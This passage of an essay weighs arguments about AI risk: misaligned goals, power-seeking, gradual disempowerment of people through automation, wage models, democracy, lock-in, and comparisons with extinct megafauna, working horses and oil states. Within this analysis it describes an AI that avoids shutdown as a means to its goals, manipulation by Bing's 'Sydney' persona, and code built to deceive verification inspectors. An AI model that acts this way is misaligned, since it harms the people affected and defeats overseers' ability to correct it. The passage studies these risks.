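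The main reason to expect a mismatch is how developers make these systems. They adjust a network until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing in its aims line by line, and more than one aim can produce the same score. An AI that learns from customers' ratings might come to aim at helping them or at pleasing them, and the difference would show only when the truth is unwelcome. Ngo adds that human desires are complicated, that current tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate, and that goals it learns in small tasks may turn into larger ones when it has more scope. An AI could do harm without being hostile, as people did when they helped to wipe out many large mammals.

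The case against starts with the gorilla comparison, which fits badly. People design AI systems, test them, discard the dangerous ones and teach them human values, and gorillas did none of this with humans. Dogs may be a better comparison, since people bred them from wolves partly for their willingness to cooperate. AI also learns from human writing, which is full of explanations of what people care about and why, so its concepts should be far less alien than those of a creature from another planet.

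People might also get the inventions without creating a rival planner. *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report by Eric Drexler for the Future of Humanity Institute, argues that automated research is the direct path to an intelligence explosion and doesn't rely on self-directed agents. Under this approach, AI services would do the research while people chose the projects.

These strong points make the claim that disaster is the default look overconfident, but they have limits. Breeders can select only for behaviour they can see, and in step 3 people understand less and less of what they see. Human writing also contains plenty of lies and schemes for getting power. Vinge suspected that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able, so competitors would favour the dangerous version.

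In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker argues that the fear of advanced AI confuses intelligence with motivation. Humans often want to dominate because natural selection rewarded it, he says, but engineers have no need to build that desire into a machine. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares, who define intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. Under that definition, any intelligent system counts as an agent that shapes the world. But an economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it.

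The usual reply is that a machine could seek power without wanting it for its own sake. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, and a robot can't fetch coffee if someone has switched it off. This argument is strongest for an AI that plans years ahead for an open-ended goal. A robot whose task ends in five minutes would gain little from seeking power. Pinker is therefore right that intelligence alone doesn't produce ambition, but companies have commercial reasons to build systems that pursue long projects, with the memory and tools to carry them out.

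Ngo's ranking of his own premises partly supports Pinker's view. He was most confident that people would build much more intelligent AIs, and least confident that they would pursue large, long-term goals. He pointed out that human success required not only intelligence but also a relentless drive to survive and thrive, and he worried that he might be reading human traits into machines.

An AI with no ambitions of its own could still be used to serve someone else's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will bring medical advances and great abundance, but it also lists takeover as a danger, either by the AI itself or by the people who control superintelligence. A perfectly obedient AI would meet Good's condition that the machine be docile, but everyone except its owner would then depend on whether the owner still had any reason to care about them.

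## The claim that institutions serve people because they need them

Until now, owners and rulers have had a practical reason to care about ordinary people, whose work they needed. Some supporters of the changed-conditions reply think that this need, more than human intelligence, explains why technology turned out well. If AI removes that need, institutions could stop serving people even if every machine obeys its owner.

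*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues at length that institutions have stayed in line with human interests only because economies, states and cultures needed people in order to thrive. This is its answer to the objection that new technology has usually improved human welfare. Earlier machines made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, so employers still needed people for everything else, which AI might also be able to do.

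### The six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these institutions in line partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on human work and thought, which limits how badly they can treat people.
3. As institutions come to rely on AI instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
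4. Institutions already reward some behaviour that is bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one institution spreads to others, for example when rich companies buy political influence.
6. If many institutions drift away from human interests together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence what happens. In the worst case they couldn't even feed themselves.

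People's combined influence can keep shrinking even if each decision to automate is sensible and each AI does its job properly. An insurer might automate its claims department because a rival has done so, and a government might automate its tax office to save money. This doesn't require a sudden takeover, a hostile AI or a big jump in ability.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that institutions treat people well because they need them, and history supports this only in part. Cotton planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers and treated them brutally. British mill owners needed their workers throughout Engels' pause, when wages lagged far behind output. Being needed seems to protect people only if they can also refuse to cooperate, by striking, moving away or rebelling. Rich countries also spend heavily on pensioners, even though nobody needs their work.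 Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote, and that the workers who pay for pensions expect to claim them one day. But no country has ever had a population whose work was worthless, so nobody can check directly how much of our good treatment comes from being useful.

### How people could lose influence

In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Most of the economy therefore depends on people, both as workers and as customers. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages and because you earn your own. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI does the work, money will by default stop flowing mainly to workers, and businesses will have less reason to make what workers want.

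Companies have several reasons to replace workers with AI. AI systems can work around the clock, and a company can copy a trained one, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers also pay payroll taxes on people and must follow safety and minimum-wage rules, few of which apply to software. Expectations about AI could speed up the change. A student who thinks AI will soon translate better than she can has little reason to spend five years learning Japanese, and the resulting shortage of good translators makes AI more attractive to employers.

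Culture is a less obvious case. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs and customs as competing to spread from person to person. Harmful ones have often spread widely, but a belief that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and eventually consume most cultural material could spread ideas without this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", an unstable and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. This is weak evidence for their claim, because Sydney spread mainly through people who found it fascinating.

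The argument about governments rests on more historical evidence. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, run offices and fight. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's view that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive. They add that states funded by oil, which depend less on taxpayers, tend to be less accountable. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken that check and could let a government stop a protest before it starts.

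Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" to describe a future in which people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but control a shrinking share of wealth and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, though entertainment might still be nearly free. Which of these to expect depends partly on wages, so economists can say something fairly precise about it.

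### What happens to wages if machines can do everything

Suppose a translator charges $200 for a report that takes her five hours, and a machine starts producing equally good translations for $20. Customers will soon pay her no more than $20, or $4 an hour. In the past, people in her position could move to work that machines couldn't do. If machines can do every task, the price of machine work will limit her pay in any job she moves to.

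The economists Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled how an economy gets to that point. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task people can. In their model, output requires many tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. For a middling value of how well tasks replace one another, and with general productivity set to 1, their formula for output is

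*Y* = 1 / (*F*²/*K* + (1 − *F*)²/*L*)

where *L* is the number of workers, *K* is the number of machines and *F* is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. The wage is the amount that one more worker would add to output. Now suppose there are ten equally important tasks and 90 machines for each worker, and that a machine is exactly as good as a person at any task it can do:

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
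|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Five | 4.0 | 3.9 | 99% |
| Nine | 52.6 | 27.7 | 53% |
| All ten | 91 | 1 | 1% |

Automation makes workers rich as long as one task still requires people. Machines have made everything else plentiful, so output depends heavily on that task, and employers compete for workers to do it. Once machines can do that task too, output rises by another 73 percent, but the wage falls by 96 percent because each worker then adds only as much as one extra machine, and there are already 90.

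A worker in this economy would see pay rise for decades, with the best year just before the collapse. The model predicts the same past wage growth whether or not a collapse is coming, so watching wages would give no warning.

A task that only people can do doesn't always protect them, though. With nine machines per worker instead of 90, the wage would already be 1 when machines could do nine of the ten tasks, because too many people would be crowding into the tenth. What matters is whether companies build machines faster than they automate tasks. Korinek and Suh simulated this race in four scenarios:

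- If automation continues slowly and never finishes, output and wages both rise at about 2 percent a year, much as they have in rich countries.
- If full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the end, and the economy goes on to grow by 18 percent a year.
- If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around year nine, once there are enough machines to make people scarce again.

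The 20-year and five-year dates come from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the simulations are not evidence about when any of this will happen. They do show that the disagreement is about how complex human tasks can get and how fast they are automated. If complexity has a limit, as Korinek and Suh suggest it might because brains are finite, wages eventually collapse however much people save and invest. Wages can rise forever if new difficult tasks never run out and automation is slow enough.

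People might also choose to keep some jobs for themselves. Korinek and Suh give the examples of priests and judges, and find that enough of these "nostalgic" jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. This seems plausible, since people still pay to watch human chess players who would lose to a phone app. But someone would have to pay for this work, and in the model there must be a lot of it, more than a few famous performers could provide.

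### Would workers end up poorer than they are now?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages, though not about influence. He assumes that AGI can do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. A worker's pay then settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace her. It stays above zero because her work frees computing power for other uses.

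Some jobs might never be automated. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep expanding, such as producing energy or growing food, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or live performance. He proves that AI will eventually do all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Fortune (2026) reported this as meaning that most human work isn't important enough to bother replacing. This is less reassuring than it sounds, since in Restrepo's model the work isn't worth automating because the people who do it have become too cheap.

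He also argues that workers as a group can't end up with lower total wages than they had before AGI. If their wages fell below that level, they could set up a zone without AI, work as before and earn their old wages there. But the economy he starts from has no computers at all. In the table above, the wage falls 96 percent from its peak and still meets his guarantee, because it ends at 1, which is what people earned without machines. Today's workers already use many machines, so the guarantee doesn't protect what they earn now. With the starting values that Korinek and Suh chose to resemble a modern economy, wages after the collapse are a little over a third of their initial level.

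Restrepo concedes that his argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land, because the zone without AI would have to compete for them. Korinek and Suh tested a version of their slow scenario in which a fixed resource, such as minerals, earns a tenth of all income. Wages peaked after about ten years, and people lost their scarcity value after 25, even though difficult tasks never ran out. But if AI also speeds up science, better technology raises the value of workers along with everything else, and wages could keep growing.

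The models differ much less on labour's share of income. If compute keeps growing and each person's work is worth a fixed amount of it, that share approaches zero. This could take a while. Restrepo cites an estimate of about 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers, and estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one brain. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the computers' capacity, so the computers would need about 16 doublings to catch up. Good algorithms could shorten the wait considerably, since a program may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

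The economics therefore supports relative disempowerment more strongly than absolute disempowerment. People could be paid well and still matter very little to the economy. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the world he describes "we would not be missed."

### Could people live off the machines instead?

Wages aren't the only income people can have. In the last row of the table, machines earn 90 for every worker, so a tax of about 30 percent on that income would restore everything workers lost when machines took over the last task. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing what it earns. A society that rich could easily afford to keep everybody comfortable.

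Kulveit and colleagues agree that people might prosper, at least for a time, if governments collected money from AI companies and redistributed it. But they worry that people would then rely completely on a state that no longer relied on them. A government that lives on taxes from workers has to keep them productive and reasonably cooperative, while one that gets its money from AI companies needs nothing from the people it supports.

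People who own shares in AI companies would depend less directly on the government. But many people own very little, and ownership may not secure influence for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution with enormous wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many of those families stayed comfortable for generations while their influence declined, which makes the example less frightening. But the comparison is limited, because the aristocrats' rivals were people who lived in the same society and needed a working legal system as much as the aristocrats did.

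### Would people keep their votes?

Voters could insist on redistribution as long as elections decide who governs. In a 2021 essay, *Is Democracy a Fad?*, Ben Garfinkel doubts that we can take such elections for granted. He points out that democracy was rare among states for thousands of years and became common only after industrialisation. If industrial economies made democracy easier to sustain, a different kind of economy could make it harder. Widespread automation would give the rich more to lose from elections, because people without wages would vote for large transfers. It would also make rebellion less threatening, because the police and army would need fewer people.

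Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries with great mineral wealth to neglect their citizens. Governments and companies pay for schools, hospitals and training partly because they profit from capable people. Drago and Laine argue that if AI supplies the profits, powerful actors will have less reason to invest in people. They want developers to build AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them, and want democracies to strengthen their institutions before citizens lose their economic value.

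Both arguments may understate the ability of established democracies to protect themselves. Rich democracies have rarely collapsed, and their politicians, judges and officers mostly accept the rules out of habit and conviction, without regularly weighing whether obeying voters is still worthwhile. Ideas about equal rights also have some influence of their own, and governments have kept paying pensions even though retired people don't fight wars. But every democracy we can study has needed its citizens' work, so the stability of these democracies is weak evidence about how stable a democracy would be without that need. The argument from incentives is a good reason to expect pressure on democracy, but we can't infer from it how much pressure habit and law would withstand.

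### Could AI represent people?

People who can't keep up with institutions run by AI could use AI themselves. A good assistant might read a thousand-page bill, explain how it affects a particular family and negotiate on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues include such "AI delegates" among their own proposals, along with faster democratic processes and requirements that people can understand what AI systems produce. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser as capable as the ones companies use, it would be surprising if people gradually lost power without noticing.

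They might notice and still be unable to stop it. A delegate can argue well, but it has little bargaining power if its client has nothing to offer or withhold. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think that making individual AI systems loyal isn't enough. A company's AI would be just as loyal to the company, which would have more to bargain with. Delegates would be most useful early on, while people still have work and votes to bargain with and could use better advice to secure rights they might not be able to win later.

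### Competition and the future nobody chose

People who saw the danger could agree to keep humans in important roles, but each company or country gains by breaking such an agreement. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls the possible result an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than foragers could, so they tended to win fights over territory, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming. Early farmers were often sicker and worse fed, but nobody could decide for humanity as a whole whether to farm.

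Assadi identifies three ways to escape this kind of pressure. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Countries could coordinate without one. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a country could ignore its rivals, as foragers on remote islands did before farmers had ships that could reach them. If these are the only ways out, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

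where each probability assumes that the earlier escapes have failed, and that neither extinction nor an AI takeover comes first. Someone who puts the three at 80, 70 and 60 percent (the numbers are invented) should think an evolutionary future at least 34 percent likely. Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate. He wants to show that a person has to be very confident of at least one escape in order to dismiss the possibility.

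Successful cooperation is fairly common. Assadi describes fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who prevented overfishing in the 1970s by limiting licences, drawing lots for fishing spots and moving along one spot each day, and who policed the system themselves. Countries also cooperated to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. AI might make agreements easier to enforce, perhaps because rival countries could jointly build machines to detect cheating.

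Such machines would have to be trustworthy, and Assadi gives an example of how hard that is to check. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to write malicious code that looks harmless to expert readers. In 2015 the task was to write a program for inspecting dismantled nuclear warheads. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

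The formula also assumes that competition always determines the outcome unless one of the three escapes stops it, and Assadi gives some evidence against this. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, and they have not lost out badly as a result. He thinks rich societies can make such choices without serious harm for now, and that technology changes too fast for the most competitive practices to take over completely. If growth eventually stopped, the competitive pressure might return. That is a reasonable worry for the distant future, but the next few decades look less predetermined than the farming example suggests. An evolutionary future also need not be bad, since Assadi defines it only as one that nobody chose.

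### Would people sit still for it?

The sociological objection is that people resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment and similar scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing and spreading without society responding. In his view, they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that slows things down. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change the rules, sometimes long before a technology has its full effect. English textile workers attacked machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI.

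Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger worker protections and stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's government controls both its economy and its public debate more tightly. These differences make it less likely that people will gradually lose power everywhere in the same way. He argues that the biggest disruption might be a "social singularity", caused by what people do because they expect powerful AI.

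Some of Jedlička's criticism is unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. His clearest example of a model that assumes no outside disruption comes from a different paper, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, special taxes on AI and cultural resistance. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that gave up the benefits of AI could fall behind countries that didn't. But Jedlička is right that they say little about organised opposition, and that they treat its failure as more likely than they have shown it to be.

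His examples don't settle whether resistance would work. He accepts that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The screenwriters had more success, but they could withhold work that studios still needed. That suggests resistance is most likely to succeed while people are still hard to replace, so a movement that formed after most jobs had gone could be too late. Conflict can also go badly. Jedlička imagines a struggle between people whose income depends on AI companies and people who have lost their livelihoods to those companies, and it isn't obvious that the second group would win or that either would govern well afterwards.

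### Why a bad turn might last

Life got worse for many workers in industrial Britain and later improved. Workers could strike, reformers could publish death rates, and politicians eventually needed working-class votes. Officials who opposed change also retired or died. A change for the worse would be much more serious if it removed these ways of correcting it. A state of affairs that is very hard to change once established is usually called lock-in.

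Lock-in can happen without anyone intending harm. Jedlička gives the example of Britain's railway companies, which used different distances between the rails until Parliament set a standard in 1846. Later engineers had to keep that standard because replacing the track and trains would have cost too much. A country that had closed its medical schools because AI diagnosed patients better could similarly find it hard to do without AI, even if it came to regret the decision.

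AI could also preserve a political order in ways that weren't possible before. Assadi points out that values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An AI system needn't age. Its owners could copy it, use error correction to protect its goals from damage, and reset it to an earlier version if those goals began to drift. If such systems made and enforced the laws, whoever chose their goals could keep a society's values fixed for a very long time. Assadi presents this as a way for humanity to choose its future instead of leaving it to competition. But the same systems would preserve a dictator's choices just as well, which could make a bad future permanent.

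Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions could stop serving people even without a dictator. In their account, past regimes that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually broke down because they depended on human labour, whereas a system that ran on AI could neglect those needs indefinitely and keep working. It is much less certain that such a system would last than their word "permanent" implies. No government has ever ruled the whole world, every empire has fallen, and a machine-run state would still face rivals, accidents and its own mistakes. But its collapse might not help the people living under it if by then they had forgotten how to run a hospital or a power grid without it.

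## Historical comparisons: large mammals, working horses, oil states and conscript armies

Nobody can observe a country that runs on machines, so researchers look to natural experiments, in which an important condition changed in some places or periods but not in others. Four often come up in arguments about AI. The extinction of large mammals tests the argument from human intelligence, because it shows how other animals fared when a more capable species arrived. Working horses, oil states and conscript armies test the argument from dependence, because in each case somebody powerful came to need a group more or less than before.

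### Large mammals

Fifty thousand years ago, South America had ground sloths as heavy as elephants, and Australia had marsupials the size of a rhinoceros. Of the 57 species of plant-eaters worldwide that weighed a tonne or more, only 11 survived to the year 1000, according to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, a review by Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024). Small animals, plants and sea creatures lost few species over the same period, and no other extinction in the last 66 million years affected large animals so selectively.

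Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014), in *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, mapped 177 mammals of 10 kilograms or more that vanished, either entirely or from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The table combines their counts with dates from Svenning and colleagues:

| Region | Large species lost | Main period of losses | First humans there |
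|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18 | Spread over a longer period | Humans evolved there |
| Europe | 19 | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, varying by area | Earlier human species |
| Asia | 38 | 60,000 to 5,000 years ago, varying by area | Earlier human species in most areas |
| Australia and New Guinea | 26 | 60,000 to 40,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* |
| North America | 43 | From 20,000–15,000 to as late as 7,000–5,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* |
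| South America | 62 | From 20,000–15,000 to as late as 7,000–5,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens* |

(Some species lived on several continents, so the counts add up to more than 177.) The 26 species Australia lost were almost all of its large mammals. Sandom and colleagues compared the share of species lost in 229 countries and regions. Losses were worst where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive and mildest in sub-Saharan Africa. Differences in how much the climate had changed explained little of this variation.

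African animals may have fared better because they had time to adapt as the humans around them slowly became better hunters. If so, a gradual arrival is safer than a sudden one, which would be mildly encouraging about AI. But the most vulnerable African species may simply have died out earlier, or tropical diseases may have kept human numbers down.

To link the extinctions to people, researchers have to date both the extinctions and people's arrival, usually by measuring how much radioactive carbon remains in bones and campfires. The youngest bone found almost certainly doesn't come from the last animal, nor the oldest campsite from the first settlers. *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* (Surovell 2026) simulates hunters who arrived 13,500 years ago and wiped out their prey in 514 years. Surovell repeatedly drew 30 random dates from the simulated bones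 and 30 from the campsites. The youngest bone typically missed the true extinction by 58 years, but the oldest campsite missed the true arrival by 486, because the first settlers were few and left little behind. In more than half of one set of runs, the animals seemed to have died out before people arrived. Because Surovell built overhunting into the model, it can't show that hunters caused the real extinctions. It does show that they could have, even if the animals seem to have disappeared a few centuries before people arrived.

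The main rival explanation is climate, which Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) argued for in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*. They used the number of dated remains to estimate roughly how many people and large animals lived in North America between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago. Animal numbers fell when temperatures fell, and showed no relationship with human numbers. Broughton and Weitzel (2018), in *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, had analysed the same dates with a simpler method and linked three cases to hunting and five to climate. Critics of the 2021 paper argued that no accurate guide to population exists for that period, and Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2022) defended their work in a published reply. If the critics are right, the data may be too poor to show a relationship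 with human numbers even if there was one.

Climate is a weaker explanation for extinctions in the rest of the world. The same animals had survived many earlier ice ages, some of them colder. Cooling in North America also can't explain why Australia lost its giant animals tens of thousands of years earlier, or why New Zealand lost its giant birds, the moas, only about 600 years ago, soon after people landed.

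The evidence that people wiped out Australia's large animals is incomplete. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia*, a study of 659 fossil ages, estimated that the animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived. Michigan Public (2025) reported on an analysis of hundreds of kangaroo teeth that also pointed towards people, although Larisa DeSantis, a palaeontologist outside the study, thought that looking at one moment in time couldn't rule out climate. But nobody has found a kill site. For decades the best candidate was a kangaroo shin bone with a deep cut in it. *Australia's First Peoples*, which re-examined the bone with a scanner, found that a crack made by the cut stops at older cracks that formed as the bone dried out, so somebody cut it long after the animal died, perhaps while collecting fossils. Science News' *An ancient bone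 recasts how Indigenous Australians treated megafauna* reports that Michael Archer, whose team had first described the bone as butchered, now says none of the millions of such fossils in Australian museums shows a human kill, though he adds that this doesn't mean people never killed these animals.

A count of bones from 20 archaeological sites in South America suggests that people there ate giant sloths, giant armadillos and relatives of the elephant, according to Ars Technica's *Megafauna was the meat of choice for South American hunters* (2025). Yet people and these animals seem to have shared the continent for about 2,500 years before the animals began to decline. *Late Pleistocene South American megafaunal extinctions associated with rise of Fishtail points* links the decline to the later spread of a new kind of spear point.

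People were probably the main cause of the loss of large mammals worldwide, though climate may have contributed in North America. If so, a more capable species can wipe out others without hating them or even noticing. The harm can also take a long time to appear, since the first 2,000 years that sloths lived alongside humans showed no sign of it.

The comparison supports a weaker version of the intelligence argument than its users often want. Neanderthals also hunted big game, with brains about as large as ours, and caused nothing on this scale. Svenning and colleagues suggest that modern humans did more damage because there were more of them and their technology kept improving, which fits the view that culture matters more than individual brainpower. The comparison with AI also fails in other ways. Mammoths, like gorillas, had no part in making the species that threatened them. People also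 hunted mammoths for food. AI has no reason to hunt people, so the closer parallel would be harm from competition for land and energy. Humans have also started to repair some of the damage. Europe's wild bison have increased more than 160-fold since the early 1960s because richer societies decided they wanted bison.

### Working horses

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. In 1910, after decades of major inventions, horses were still indispensable on farms, on roads and in war. By 1960 they were obsolete in all three, and the number in the United States had fallen by 85 percent, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that people would become less important in production in the same way.

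He also gave an early version of the changed-conditions reply. In a 1982 passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016), he wrote that past experience could no longer guide us because machines had gone from replacing muscle to replacing "the functions of the human nervous system".

The horse comparison is useful mainly because the number of working horses rose during the nineteenth century, when steam engines were already in use, before it collapsed. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), puts the English peak at 3.25 million in 1901, about seventy years after the first passenger railways. Trains could carry coal between cities but couldn't deliver it to cellars, so more rail freight meant more horse-drawn carts. Steam engines were also too heavy for most fields, while new reaping machines needed horses to pull them. Machines took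 over part of the work and made the rest more valuable, much as wages rise in Korinek and Suh's model until machines can do the last task. Petrol engines were small enough to do the remaining work, and by 1924 fewer than two million working horses were left in England.

In his short 2025 essay *Horses*, the AI researcher Andy Jones concludes that "Progress in engines was steady. Equivalence to horses was sudden." By his account, engines improved about 20 percent a decade for two centuries, which would make them nearly 40 times better. Horses "didn't notice" for the first 120 years, and then 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

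Jones is right about the delay but exaggerates the speed. By official counts, American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, 19 million in 1930, under 8 million in 1950 and 3 million in 1960. The number fell by about 60 percent in Jones's two decades, from 1930 to 1950, and by nearly 90 percent over the full 45 years. Early tractors could plough but were too clumsy to weed between rows of growing maize, so many farmers kept horses for weeding until more agile tractors arrived in the 1920s. Even then, a farmer who already owned a healthy horse and grew his own hay had little reason to hurry. People who expect AI to spread slowly can therefore fairly cite the horse as an example too.

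Economists sometimes reply to Leontief with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better one can't do everything at once. When Tabarrok (2025) used it to argue that human-level AI wouldn't make labour worthless, readers asked the question that became the title of his follow-up, *What About The Horses?* Horses, too, must have had a comparative advantage in something. Clark's answer is that every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage wouldn't have covered its feed. So even if comparative advantage guarantees that some work is worth doing, the pay may be too low to live on.

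Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, also used horses to show that the usual measure of productivity, output per worker, can be misleading. If a farm's harvest stays the same while tractors replace horses, the harvest per horse keeps rising until no horses are left. Rising output per worker therefore doesn't prove that workers are safe from replacement.

Leontief's warning seemed right in 1982, when American unemployment passed 10 percent after rising from one recession to the next. But the rise stopped there, and for decades afterwards people kept finding new work, which horses never did, because people can retrain and use new tools. This is the best evidence against comparing workers to horses. It is not conclusive, though, because demand for horses had also been steady up to 1900.

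A different objection is that horses own nothing and cannot vote. An owner who no longer needed a horse could sell it for meat, and owners decided how many foals to breed. People have savings and houses, decide for themselves whether to have children, and can vote to tax the machines. This large difference makes a 90 percent fall in the human population a silly forecast. But the objection relies on people's rights, not their wages. Many people own little beyond their ability to work, and "Gradual Disempowerment" and "The Intelligence Curse" question whether voting rights would keep their force once nobody needed the voters. The horse comparison can't settle that question because horses had no rights to lose.

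The United States again has more than 6 million horses, most of them kept for riding, racing and company. They probably live better than the horses that pulled city trams, which usually wore out within a few years even though their owners badly needed them. Today's horses live in comfort although people no longer need their work, and people decide how many of them there will be.

### Oil states

Oil states come closer to the case the dependence argument describes, because they involve people and governments. A government that sells oil can pay for its army and ministries without taxing its citizens' work. If rulers listen to citizens because they need tax revenue, we would expect governments funded by oil to listen less.

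The political scientist Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared democracy scores with the size of oil and mineral exports in 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, allowing for income and several other differences. Countries that relied more on oil were less democratic, including outside the Middle East. Ross suggested several reasons. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out benefits, which weakens demands for a say in government. They can also afford large security forces. And oil makes a country rich without creating the educated urban workforce that has often pushed for democracy elsewhere.

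Comparisons between countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and it had a king before anyone drilled there. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed this problem by following 168 countries through time, with data going back as far as 1800. They found no pattern of countries becoming less democratic as their resource income grew, even in comparison with neighbours that lacked resources. In many of their tests, more resource income went with slightly more democracy. On this view, many oil states are dictatorships because they were already dictatorships before they had oil income.

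Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's own data. Before the 1970s, foreign companies owned most of the world's oil industry and kept much of the profit. Then governments took over the wells. If the oil curse works through government revenue, it should be weak before that change and strong after it. Andersen and Ross found that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely only in the later period. An effect that appears only after someone splits the data is always a little suspicious, but here the theory gives a good reason for the split. In 2011, the political scientist Kristopher Ramsay had also found that higher oil income reduced democracy. He studied price rises caused by natural disasters in distant oil regions, which are unrelated to an exporter's politics.

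Oil probably helps existing autocrats stay in power but doesn't usually destroy established democracies. Norway is the standard example of a democracy that handled oil well. It had been a democracy with a competent civil service for generations when it found its first major oilfield in 1969. It put the profits into a public fund, now worth around 2 trillion dollars, or more than 300,000 dollars for each Norwegian. Its governments aim to spend only about 3 percent of the fund a year. But established democracies with oil can still fail, as Venezuela's did when elected leaders dismantled its checks on power after four decades.

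Norway is also a somewhat weaker test than it seems, because its government still taxes its people heavily and its hospitals, schools and shops still need staff. Norwegians chose to keep relying on citizens' work and treated the oil as savings. An optimist can say that a democracy could handle the income from AI in the same way, but a country where AI did nearly all the work could keep depending on its workers only by giving up much of what AI offered.

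The small Gulf monarchies fit the dependence argument even less well. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but many have few rights, and the state can send them home. Citizens get free schooling, health care and often a comfortable government job. The state depends on the migrants' work much more than the citizens', yet it treats the citizens better. Citizens still can't vote their rulers out, which puts them close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. But their rulers are relatives, neighbours and fellow believers who have some reason to fear them. An AI company's owners might have no such ties to the people they affect, and no reason to fear them.

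### Conscript armies

Mass armies test the dependence argument in the opposite direction, since they made governments need ordinary people more. If the argument is right, ordinary people should have got something in return.

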